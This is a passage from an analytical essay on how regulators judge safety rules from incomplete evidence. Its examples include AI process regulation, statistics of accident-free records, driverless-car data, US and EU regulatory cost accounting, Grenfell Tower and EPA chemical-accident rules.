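These are good reasons to distrust a lack of evidence, but they don't show that the hidden evidence is alarming. Companies sometimes publish worrying findings about their own systems, and researchers who study dangers have their own reasons to look for dramatic results. A reviewer who thinks the evidence is biased needs to find better evidence rather than assume the worst.

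### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, whereas a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules can supply the missing knowledge.

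They propose 15 goals, none of which depends on knowing in advance which AI risks are serious:

| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Study the risks | A government AI institute |
| Find out what exists | Registration of the most advanced systems; basic information about their scale and intended behaviour; records of the computing power developers use |
| Assess risks | Internal assessments; independent assessments; plans to reduce risks |
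| Follow systems in use | Monitoring reports; incident reports |
| Prepare for trouble | Records of security measures; records of shutdown procedures |
| Let others use the information | Access to documents for authorities and, in redacted form, the public; comparison of developers' documents in court; labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers |

By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully met nine of these goals and partly met five. The United States and the United Kingdom had each fully met only one, by setting up an institute.

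Most of the goals involve writing things down, which a company may otherwise have good reason to avoid. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design fault may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. If every developer has to document risks, and courts can compare the results, careless developers have the most to fear.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection that these requirements would be a burden by arguing that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. But a rule that makes companies do what they already do may produce little new information, so the gain has to come from independent checks, comparable reports and the developers that made no such promises. Casper and colleagues also call the harm from some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI, but even a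 small effort is wasted if nobody reads the reports.

A government can also broaden what it accepts as evidence. In September 2024, the month he vetoed California's AI safety bill, Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), counts modelling, simulations, comparisons with past cases and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the science of AI is too immature for a standard as narrow as the one in medicine, where evidence-based policy often gives priority to randomised trials. They warn of "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms". They recommend more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of harmful events, but don't support any particular bill.

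Rishi Bommasani also led the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise, so the two sides disagree less on this point than their argument suggests. Accepting models as evidence would let someone defend a rule before the first disaster, but it would also let a company pay for a model that shows no danger. A reviewer should ask each side for a prediction from its model that someone could check soon, such as how often a safeguard will fail in tests.

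### Keeping every rule or keeping the informative ones

These arguments support two different conclusions that people often treat as one. The first is that governments should keep precautionary rules by default until opponents show that the hazard is small. The second, which is weaker, is that governments should give priority to rules that produce evidence and be readier to change the rest.

Suppose one boiler rule requires an expensive safety valve, and another requires firms to report every crack they find. A government that keeps rules by default will keep both, while one that puts evidence first will keep the reporting rule and may drop the valve if several years of reports show that the boilers hardly ever crack. If it repealed the reporting rule first as mere paperwork, it would find it much harder to judge whether the valve is needed.

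Casper and colleagues argue for the second conclusion. The political imbalance doesn't justify keeping every rule either, since companies object to bad rules as well as good ones. The possibility of irreversible harm supports keeping some protective rules by default, because reports may come too late. If the first serious crack could destroy a town, the government should keep the valve while it collects the reports. But it should be able to explain why the damage would be so severe and what it is doing to learn more, because otherwise the default will last forever.

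### Tobacco, fossil fuels and hindsight

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence about AI with earlier ones about tobacco and fossil fuels. They present three unattributed quotations, each calling for better evidence before the government acts, and invite readers to guess the subject. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and the third is from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about California's AI bill.

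One objection is that everyone now knows tobacco proved harmful. People have also asked for more evidence about hazards that turned out to be small. The United States required a cancer warning on products containing the sweetener saccharin from 1977, because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. It dropped the warning in 2000 after scientists concluded that the finding did not apply to people. If the quiz had used saccharin instead of tobacco, the same request for evidence could have sounded wise.

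Tobacco is also an awkward comparison because the US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the doctor who testified a year later was resisting strong evidence. For the most serious AI risks, there is often little evidence either way. The hole in the ozone layer is a closer comparison. Scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it, as the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote.

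The comparisons can't show that AI is dangerous, but they do suggest a question we can ask without hindsight, which is whether the people calling for more evidence also control it. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped the company deny the urgency of the risks of smoking and later called demands for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". AI developers also know things about their systems that outsiders can't easily find out, which may or may not be alarming.

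The saccharin case also shows why the type of rule matters. American regulators proposed a ban in 1977, but Congress suspended it, required the warning label and asked for more research. People could keep using saccharin while scientists investigated, so the false alarm did much less harm than it would have under a ban.

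## What a record without incidents can show

Both sides of this debate cite clean records, and simple statistics show how strongly a decade without incidents supports either side.

### The rule of three

In the 1990s, surgeons taking up keyhole surgery began to report series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them of a formula that Hanley and Lippman-Hand had discussed in 1983. If something has not happened in *n* trials, its true probability could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out a risk much above 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

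To see where the 3 comes from, suppose each operation carries a 3% risk. The chance of completing 100 operations without an incident is then 0.97 to the 100th power, or about 5%. At a higher risk, a clean record would be rarer. By convention, statisticians set aside any risk that would produce the record less than 5% of the time and call the highest remaining risk, here about 3%, the 95% upper bound. The formula works well for more than about 30 trials.

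The same formula works for machines. Suppose 1,000 machines of a new type each run for a year without a serious accident. The true rate could still be 0.003 accidents per machine per year. If the industry grew to 100,000 machines, that rate would mean 300 accidents a year.

The rule of three also applies after a safeguard is removed. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and starts putting low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in ordinary beds. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest, but by that rule the risk could still be 3% per patient. Similarly, if a government repeals a safety rule and then sees no accidents, the risk could still be significant.

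However, the upper bound can be much higher than the best estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new dye that radiologists inject before taking images. The old dye caused a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients. The new one has caused none in 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old dye. But nobody had a reason to think the new dye was so dangerous. When Winkler and colleagues started from the assumption that it was probably about as risky as the old one, and then took account of the 167 patients, they estimated the risk at 0.022%.

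That estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. If the new dye were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients, so the record is hardly any help in distinguishing the risks of the two dyes. Winkler and colleagues also tried a range of starting assumptions that were meant to be neutral, and the upper bound varied from almost zero to 1.8%. Two reviewers with different starting assumptions could therefore reasonably disagree about the risk, even with the same record.

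Using the upper bound to be cautious can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When Winkler and colleagues used the rule of three to set the rate of false alarms, they put her chance of being ill at 1.8%. With their best estimate of that rate, the chance was 5.3%. Assuming more false alarms made the illness look less likely. In a simplification review, treating 300 accidents a year as the likely result of repeal would exaggerate what the rule achieves.

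### Comparing the explanations

Another way to use a clean record is to ask how likely it would be under each explanation. If disasters happen independently and at a constant average rate, statisticians can use a Poisson model, in which

*chance of no disasters = e^(−rate × years)*

where *e* is about 2.718. Suppose there would be one disaster every 50 years without a rule, and one every 500 years with it if it works. If the rule does nothing, the chance of ten quiet years is 82%. If it works, the chance is 98%. The record is therefore only 1.2 times as likely if the rule works, and someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now be about 54% confident that it does.

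To become 95% confident, that person would need a record 20 times as likely if the rule works as if it doesn't. This would take about 166 years without a disaster, so a rule adopted in 1860 would only now have a long enough record. Even if the rule worked by this standard, there would be a 28% chance of at least one disaster in that time.

So far this leaves out the possibility that there was never a hazard. Under that explanation, a clean record is certain. Suppose someone begins by giving all three explanations the same chance:

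| Explanation | At the start | After 10 quiet years | After 50 | After 166 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule does nothing | 33% | 29% | 16% | 2% |
| The rule works | 33% | 35% | 40% | 41% |
| There was never a hazard | 33% | 36% | 44% | 57% |

Each year without an incident is slightly better evidence that there was never a hazard than that the rule works, because even a working rule lets through an occasional disaster. The rule's defenders therefore can't use a clean record to show that there was anything to prevent.

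But ten years without incidents don't help critics much either. They raise the probability that there was never a hazard by only about two percentage points. Repeal would be harmless if the rule did nothing or if there was no hazard. The combined probability of those two has fallen from 67% to 65%, so the case for repeal is slightly weaker than before. Someone who had good reason to keep the rule at the start of the decade almost certainly still does.

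A single disaster would be much more informative. It would prove that the hazard was real, but it would also suggest that the rule was failing, because one disaster in ten years is about eight times as likely if the rule does nothing as if it works.

### When silence means something

Now suppose a different hazard caused 20 accidents a year before the government adopted a rule. If the rule did nothing, the chance of a year without accidents would be about one in 500 million, and the chance of two months without any would be less than 4%. Officials could therefore be confident after only two months that something had changed, though they would still have to check that firms hadn't simply stopped using the dangerous machine.

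How much a record without accidents can show depends on how many accidents officials would expect without the rule, which depends on the base rate and the amount of activity they observe. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. Reported injuries were more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the first distance and two months to cover the second.

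Smaller differences take much longer to detect. If driverless cars had 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, the same fleet would need about 500 years to have a good chance of showing it. With a 5% difference, it would need nearly 10,000 years. A safety rule that prevents one accident in twenty may be well worth having, but hardly any reviewers could detect its effect from accident records alone.

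When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, the cars of Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, who serve as a comparison group. In three cities, its cars had no recorded crashes that seriously injured or killed anyone. Multiplying the human crash rate by Waymo's mileage gives the number that human drivers would have been expected to have:

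| City | Miles without a driver | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Chance that human drivers would have had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction for all three cities, but the evidence is far stronger in Los Angeles than in Atlanta, where human drivers could easily have had a clean record by luck. The comparison also addresses the possibility that there was no hazard, because human drivers had serious crashes on nearby streets.

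Waymo has a stake in the result, but other researchers can check it, since a federal order requires companies to report every driverless crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag opens. The count of serious crashes may still be incomplete, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and marks it as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

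Poor reporting can make a record look clean. If a hazard causes 20 accidents a year but officials hear of only one in ten, they will get two reports a year on average, with a 14% chance of getting none in a given year. *Missing data as data* uses burglary as an example. If 99% of a city's residents say they have not been burgled, burglary is probably rare, but if only 10% of residents have answered, it may not be. For medical trials in which "no serious adverse effects were seen", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

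The records also have to contain enough detail. A safety monitor in a driverless car can brake when there is no danger or fail to brake when there is. The second mistake is usually worse, but some logs record only that the monitor made a mistake, not which kind. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that even someone who tries to interpret such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

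### Software that must almost never fail

For some systems, nobody could collect enough years without incidents to show that they are safe enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software for uses such as controlling an aircraft, where engineers might want at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this standard would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the expected wait for a single failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

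They considered several ways around the problem, including fixing each fault as it appeared and predicting the final version's reliability from the rate of improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they calculated that finding the last necessary fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of the software and use the output that most versions agreed on. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, and the failures were independent, two versions would hardly ever fail together. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli pointed out that joint failures could be hundreds of times more common than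 engineers had assumed, and a 100-year test would still probably not reveal one.

Their argument applies mainly to software that has to react many times a second. If a system handles only one input a day, and engineers can simulate each input in a tenth of a second, they could run the necessary tests in about 16 months. For flight software, nobody could give reviewers statistical proof of a safety rule's benefit, and a manufacturer couldn't prove the rule unnecessary with a few thousand hours without incidents. Reviewers and manufacturers would both need other evidence, such as near misses or an estimate of the harm that would have occurred without the rule.

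A very long run of successful tests can make an assessor less confident in the software. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines a sceptic who suspects that the tests are not independent. As successes accumulate, the sceptic's confidence rises to a peak, then falls towards zero. One interpretation is that the sceptic begins to suspect that the engineers keep repeating the same easy test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that this doesn't happen if the assessor thinks the software may have no faults, because that would also explain a perfect record.

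### AI systems that keep changing

The calculations for boilers and disasters assumed a constant rate of incidents. This may be reasonable for boilers, which work much as they did ten years ago, but AI developers often replace their models within months, and people keep finding new uses for them. Three years without an incident may therefore combine the records of several different systems.

Suppose the chance of a disaster is 0.1% in the first year and doubles every year as the systems become more capable. The first five years have a 97% chance of passing without a disaster. In the next five, the chance of at least one disaster is about 71%. Someone who reviewed the rules after five years would probably have a clean record, but it would come from the period when the risk was lowest. If developers were making the systems safer each year, the old record would make the future risk look too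 high.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much an old record might be worth after a much smaller change. In its example, a driverless car has driven in a city through autumn and winter without a failure, and an assessor wants to know how safe it will be in spring and summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous, and takes the most pessimistic view that the evidence allows, 1,000 traffic situations without a failure in winter count as only about 120 in summer. The car's software stays the same in this example, whereas replacing an AI model changes the system itself, so the old record may be worth even less.

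A short test of a new model can also miss failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports tests that gave language models the same prompts repeatedly. The estimated failure rate was close to zero with few repetitions and rose as the number grew. At the most predictable setting, the models failed about 5.5% of the time. A model with that failure rate would pass ten tries in a row more than half the time.

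But heavy use can reveal common failures quickly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. If a chatbot answered 100 million questions a day and gave a dangerous answer once in a million times, it would give about 100 dangerous answers a day. A day without one would be strong evidence that the rate had fallen, provided someone was checking the answers.

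## Whether reviews count benefits as carefully as costs

Accident records rarely settle whether a safety rule works, so simplification reviews depend heavily on official estimates. Critics of simplification complain that officials add up a rule's costs in detail but barely look at what it prevents, while critics of regulation say agencies exaggerate the benefits and overlook most of the cost.

### How the ten-for-one order keeps its accounts

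Executive Order 14192 asks US agencies for ten repeals for every new rule. The cost of an agency's new rules, minus the savings from its repeals, must also fit within a yearly allowance. In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to count as savings only the effects that they have traditionally counted as costs.

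His example is medical bills. When a safety rule keeps people out of hospital, agencies have usually recorded the lower bills as a benefit of the rule. If an agency repeals the rule and the bills go up again, it should not subtract the increase from the savings.

Suppose two rules each cost firms $50 million a year. One prevents $80 million of harm a year and the other prevents $10 million. Repealing either rule gives the agency a $50 million credit in the accounts, but repealing the first makes the country $30 million a year worse off, while repealing the second makes it $40 million better off.

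Clark pointed out that agencies must still weigh benefits elsewhere. Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, requires them to assess the costs and benefits of each rule or repeal, unless the law forbids it, and to go ahead only if the benefits justify the costs. An agency that followed this order would keep the first rule. Supporters of the accounts can also say that every budget works this way, since a family's budget records what things cost and the family decides separately what is worth buying. Still, an agency that needs savings has more reason to search for expensive rules than for the harm they prevent.

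Reviews count costs carefully. Agencies can't claim savings on money that firms have already spent, or claim that repealing a recent rule saves more than the rule was supposed to cost, unless they have new evidence. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, from the office Clark led, also covers timing. At a 7% discount rate, a permanent rule that costs $200 million a year costs a total of $2.9 billion in today's money. Postponing a $200 million reporting duty for one year saves the equivalent of only $14 million a year, so an agency can't use a short delay to offset the cost of a permanent rule.

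Clark's guidance even covers some of the unseen costs that Sunstein worried about. If a rule change lets a company sell a product it couldn't sell before, the agency can count the product's value to buyers and sellers as a saving, but the guidance provides no similar way to count unseen harm.

The accounts also generally count a new rule only if officials consider it significant, but they count any repeal or simpler form that saves money, however small. OIRA explains that significant rules impose most of the measurable costs, and that it wanted to give agencies an incentive to remove small burdens too. *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results* (Owens, 2026), a post for the campaign group Americans for Prosperity, reports 646 deregulatory actions, five regulatory ones and net savings of about $211.8 billion for fiscal year 2025. Because the method leaves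 out lost benefits, the total can't show whether the country gained or lost overall.

### Benefits without a price

Agencies follow Circular A-4, the 2003 instructions that Trump's order reinstated, for the separate weighing of costs and benefits. The circular includes a good deal of guidance on unquantified benefits, which are those an official analysis mentions without giving a number.

Under the circular, agencies should put a money value on each important effect if they can. If they can't, they should give a physical quantity, such as the number of illnesses prevented. If they can't do that either, they should describe the effect and explain why they can't quantify it. The circular warns that the option with the largest calculated net benefit may not be the best one when important effects are missing from the calculation. In such cases it recommends a break-even analysis, a calculation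 of how large the missing benefits would have to be to justify the cost.

These instructions apply to both costs and benefits, so the written rules treat the two evenly. But the circular leaves officials to judge how much weight an unquantified benefit deserves. A minister who reads only the summary may see a cost of $50 million next to a sentence about fewer asthma attacks, and could easily treat that benefit as worth nothing.

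### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

Until recently, uncounted benefits were not much of a problem for air pollution rules, because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had valued the health effects of pollution in dollars for decades. The most important pollutant was PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres wide that people breathe deep into their lungs. The agency estimated how many early deaths a rule would prevent and multiplied that number by a dollar value per death. When it tightened the national limit on PM2.5 in 2024, it predicted that the change would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net benefits in 2032.

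In January 2026, The New York Times reported that the EPA would stop considering the lives saved by limiting air pollution (*E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution*, 2026). In its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, which are used mostly in power plants, the agency confirmed that it "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone" but would continue to estimate emissions until it had enough confidence in its models (EPA, 2026). According to an internal email that The New York Times obtained, the policy applied to every proposal from the agency's air office, including the repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants.

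EPA argued that its old figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected particularly to a shortcut that multiplies each ton of pollution by an average national benefit. A ton released near a city reaches far more people than a ton released in a desert, so the average may be badly wrong for a particular rule. EPA also said the effects become harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner, and it plans to examine whether to treat improvements below the legal limit separately.

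An EPA spokesperson told Axios that not putting a price on health effects did not mean ignoring them (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). Lee Zeldin, the agency's head, also promised that the EPA would still consider lives saved when it set limits (ABC News, 2026).

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had never hidden the uncertainty and had published ranges, tested other assumptions, and changed its methods when outside scientists recommended it. They also cite scientific reviews that found no level below which the particles are harmless, and some studies in which added pollution did more harm in cleaner air than in dirty air. If those studies are right, the old figures may have been too low. Hubbell led the team that built the agency's software for estimating benefits, so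 he is defending his own work, but anyone can check the main complaint against the turbine analysis.

EPA didn't know how often companies would build a new, more efficient type of turbine. It assumed they would build two to four every five years, made further assumptions about fuel prices and how often the turbines would run, and calculated that the rule would save between $33.8 million and $87 million in total at a 3% discount rate. EPA gave a range for uncertain costs but no dollar value for uncertain health effects.

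The analysis also counts fuel savings over each new turbine's 30-year life, but estimates emissions only up to 2032. EPA acknowledged leaving out later emission reductions and the later running costs of stricter pollution controls.

The missing figure may not have mattered much for this rule. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form both ozone and fine particles. EPA's yearly estimates through 2032 add up to between 765 tons less pollution and 220 tons more than under the old standards. A stricter version that the agency proposed in 2024 would have cut pollution more, and EPA valued its health benefits at the time at $27 million to $92 million a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*. The policy matters most for large rules because, according to Hubbell and Krupnick, preventing early deaths from fine particles and ozone has accounted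 for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades.

EPA also complained that most of the benefits of many air rules came from reducing fine particles and ozone, even when the rules were aimed at something else. But under Circular A-4, agencies should consider important side effects, whether good or bad. Sunstein saw a drawback in a stricter arsenic limit because some households might switch to more dangerous private wells. Anyone who accepts that argument should also count cleaner air as a benefit of a mercury rule.

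EPA had good reason to worry about false precision, especially in its national averages. A wider range would have addressed that concern, and Circular A-4 already calls for one.

### Urgent proposals in Europe

In the European Union, the dispute has been about whether officials did the analysis at all. Civil society groups complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. Their complaints concerned three sets of proposals that the European Commission had treated as urgent. One, part of the first omnibus, cut back large companies' duties to check their suppliers for human rights abuses and environmental damage. Another relaxed environmental conditions for farmers after widespread protests, and the third strengthened the law against migrant smuggling.

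The Commission prepared all of the proposals without an impact assessment. It also gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft omnibus, although even its fast-track procedure allows 48. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (November 2025) found that the Commission had interpreted urgency too broadly, kept poor records of why it skipped steps, and failed to consult a broad and balanced range of people on the omnibus and farming proposals. It concluded that the procedural failings together amounted to maladministration.

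The complainants said that in the farming case, the shorter paper used in place of an impact assessment came out seven months after the law had passed. They also said that the paper on the omnibus mostly described what business associations had asked for.

The Commission answered that its Better Regulation rules on preparing laws are working tools rather than binding law, that they allow exceptions in urgent cases, and that it had collected all the relevant evidence. In the omnibus case, companies would soon have had to comply with demanding reporting duties, so waiting would have cost them money. That was a good reason to postpone the duties quickly, but a weaker reason to change their content without a full study. The EU passed the postponement as a separate law in April 2025.

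In February 2026, the Commission agreed to keep better records and consider clearer criteria for urgency. Its April 2026 communication on better regulation listed four things it would consider: shocks or crises, the consequences of not acting, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The communication also set minimum contents for the shorter evidence papers, including the problem, the chosen measures and their main effects. These minimum contents did not include a summary of what outside groups had said, which the Commission had promised in February.

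Anjinho closed the cases on June 23, 2026, because the Commission had broadly agreed to act on her recommendations. But in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), she called "political context" too vague and worried that urgent procedures could become the usual way of making EU law. She also thought the three months allowed for publishing an evidence paper might be too long when a law can pass within a few months.

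The inquiry did not cover the Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act, so it made no finding against that proposal. Anjinho examined procedures rather than the merits of the laws. A full assessment of the omnibus might have supported the Commission's choices. The smuggling case also shows that the Commission sometimes skips an assessment when it wants stricter rules.

### Deregulation and Grenfell Tower

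A policy of cutting rules can also discourage officials from improving existing ones. On June 14, 2017, a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry into the fire published its final report in September 2024.

Britain had by then had offset rules of its own for several years. From 2011, ministers who wanted to add a cost to business had to remove an equal one, and the government later raised the ratio to two for one and then three for one. A fire at Lakanal House, another London block, had killed six people in 2009, and in 2013 the coroner asked the department in charge of building regulations to review its fire safety guidance, which builders found hard to understand. The department had not finished the review when Grenfell burned.

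The inquiry found that the deregulation policy had dominated the department's thinking so much that "even matters affecting the safety of life were ignored, delayed or disregarded". Eric Pickles, the minister in charge from 2010 to 2015, had told the inquiry that the policy did not apply to building regulations. The inquiry rejected this because documents from the time and his officials' evidence contradicted it.

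This is stronger evidence than a complaint from people who opposed the policy, because the inquiry could question ministers under oath and read internal papers. But it does not show that deregulation alone caused the disaster. The inquiry also blamed dishonest manufacturers, weak testing and certification, and incompetence among the firms that refurbished the tower. In a test the government commissioned in 2001, ten years before the first offset rule, a similar kind of cladding burned violently, and officials neither published the result nor tightened the rules.

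The Grenfell case also wouldn't appear in a study of repealed rules, because the government did not repeal the guidance. Officials had good reason to improve it but left it unclear.

### Do agencies exaggerate the benefits?

Critics of regulation also cite evidence of one-sided accounting. McLaughlin and Mulligan (2020), in *Three Myths about Federal Regulation*, report that US agencies issued 36,255 final rules between 2007 and 2016 and put a money value on both costs and benefits for only 137 of them. In an earlier count of 53,838 rules from 2001 to 2014, 246 had figures for costs and 160 had figures for benefits. Many federal rules are routine and hardly need economic study, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but they do show that agencies often fail to count costs, not just benefits.

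McLaughlin and Mulligan's best example is the first Trump administration's proposed rule on rebates, the payments that drug companies make to health insurers to win their business. The health department wanted to ban these payments in part of the Medicare programme and expected the ban to transform how the industry set prices. Yet its cost estimate, 0.03% of the revenue affected, covered only the time people would spend reading the rule, checking contracts and filling in forms, and left out any effects on competition and prices.

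McLaughlin and Mulligan also describe a rule restricting short-term health insurance, for which officials estimated no cost. The president's Council of Economic Advisers later put the cost at $13 billion a year. Mulligan had been the council's chief economist. The council's figure is also an estimate, so it can't prove how large the original mistake was. McLaughlin and Mulligan chose their examples to show neglected costs and left a full analysis of benefits to later research.

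A better test is to compare agencies' predictions with what happened. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, does this for 28 rules, mostly American ones on the environment and workplace safety. The original estimate of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. This seems to suggest that reviewers should expect rules to cost less than agencies predict.

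But for rules from EPA and the workplace safety agency, officials had overestimated the cost of each unit of pollution control about as often as they had underestimated it. Estimates of total cost were often too high because the rules had achieved less than officials expected. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to buy a filter for $10,000 each, at a total cost of $10 million. If only 600 do so, the rule costs $6 million, but it also removes less pollution. The agency has then overestimated both the cost and the benefit, even though it got the price of a filter right.

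Harrington and his colleagues found a clearer bias in cost estimates for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits. Agencies consistently overestimated the unit costs of these rules, partly because they didn't foresee the cheaper methods that firms would find.

In 2005, the White House budget office looked at benefits as well as costs, using comparisons for 47 rules. It judged that agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs in 22 cases, underestimated it in 14 and got it about right in 11. It concluded that agencies overestimated both benefits and costs, but benefits more often. In a 2006 review that included more rules, Harrington agreed that agencies tended to overestimate both, but found no clear bias in the ratio.

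None of these collections was a random sample, because researchers can check only the rules that somebody gathered data on afterwards. Benefits are also much harder to check than costs, so the comparisons are weakest for rules that prevent unseen harm. A researcher can ask a factory what it paid for a filter, but has to estimate how many people would have fallen ill without it, so the figure treated as the actual outcome may be another forecast.

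They therefore don't establish that agencies usually exaggerate benefits more than costs, or the reverse. The evidence is firmer for particular practices. The ten-for-one accounts leave out lost benefits by design, EPA has stopped putting a dollar value on some health effects but still does so for uncertain costs, and the Commission consulted too narrowly on two proposals that loosened obligations. It is also well documented that agencies often leave indirect costs out of their estimates. Nobody has yet shown how often any of these practices led a government to make the wrong decision about a rule.

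## Chemical safety rules: repeated repeal and restoration

Since 2017, EPA has added requirements meant to prevent chemical accidents, rescinded most of them, restored them, and proposed to rescind most of them again. It estimated the cost each time but never estimated how many accidents the requirements would prevent.

The duties are part of the Risk Management Program, which EPA set up in 1996 under the Clean Air Act. The program covers about 11,500 plants that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals, including refineries, food factories and farm suppliers. Each plant has to work out how its worst possible accident would affect the neighbours, plan against accidents, and file a summary of its plan with EPA.

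On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency workers responding to the fire. President Barack Obama ordered a review of chemical safety, and EPA amended the program in January 2017, a week before he left office. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA final rule amends chemical plant risk management requirements*, the agency said the changes would help prevent accidents like the one at West.

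### Three ways to prevent an accident

Plants have had to audit their own compliance every three years since the program began. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017) required them to hire an outside auditor after a serious accident. A plant's own employees may overlook a fault they have grown used to, or hesitate to report one that would be expensive to fix.

The amendments also required plants to investigate the root cause of an incident. If a pump leaks, a mechanic can replace the seal, but an investigator looking for the root cause might find that managers had halved the maintenance budget, in which case other pumps may soon leak too.

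Finally, refineries, paper mills and chemical manufacturers had to study safer ways of running their most hazardous processes. The best option is usually to use less of a dangerous chemical or replace it. A plant can also build a blast wall, which, unlike an alarm or a checklist, still works if the power fails and everyone has fled.

When EPA restored these duties in 2024, it left out paper mills but required 662 refineries and chemical plants to adopt at least one protective measure, not just study the options. These plants had recently had an accident, stood within a mile of a similar plant, or used hydrogen fluoride to make petrol.

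### Four decisions and their figures

The first Trump administration tried to delay the 2017 amendments, but a federal court ruled against the delay in August 2018. EPA then rescinded all three duties in its *RMP Reconsideration Final Rule* (2019), citing lower costs, security concerns and consistency with the federal workplace safety agency's rules.

The Biden administration restored the duties in March 2024. A year later, during Trump's second term, EPA announced that it would reconsider them. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in February, would no longer require existing plants to study and adopt safer alternatives, though new processes would still need a study. It proposes either abolishing outside audits or keeping them for ten years at plants that have had two accidents in five years. It would still require root-cause investigations.

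These are the agency's own figures for each decision:

| Year | Decision | Yearly cost or saving | Accident evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Add the duties | Cost of about $132 million | About 1,500 accidents in 2004–2013, with damage of about $275 million a year |
| 2019 | Rescind them | Saving of about $88 million | Accident rates no lower in places with similar rules on safer alternatives |
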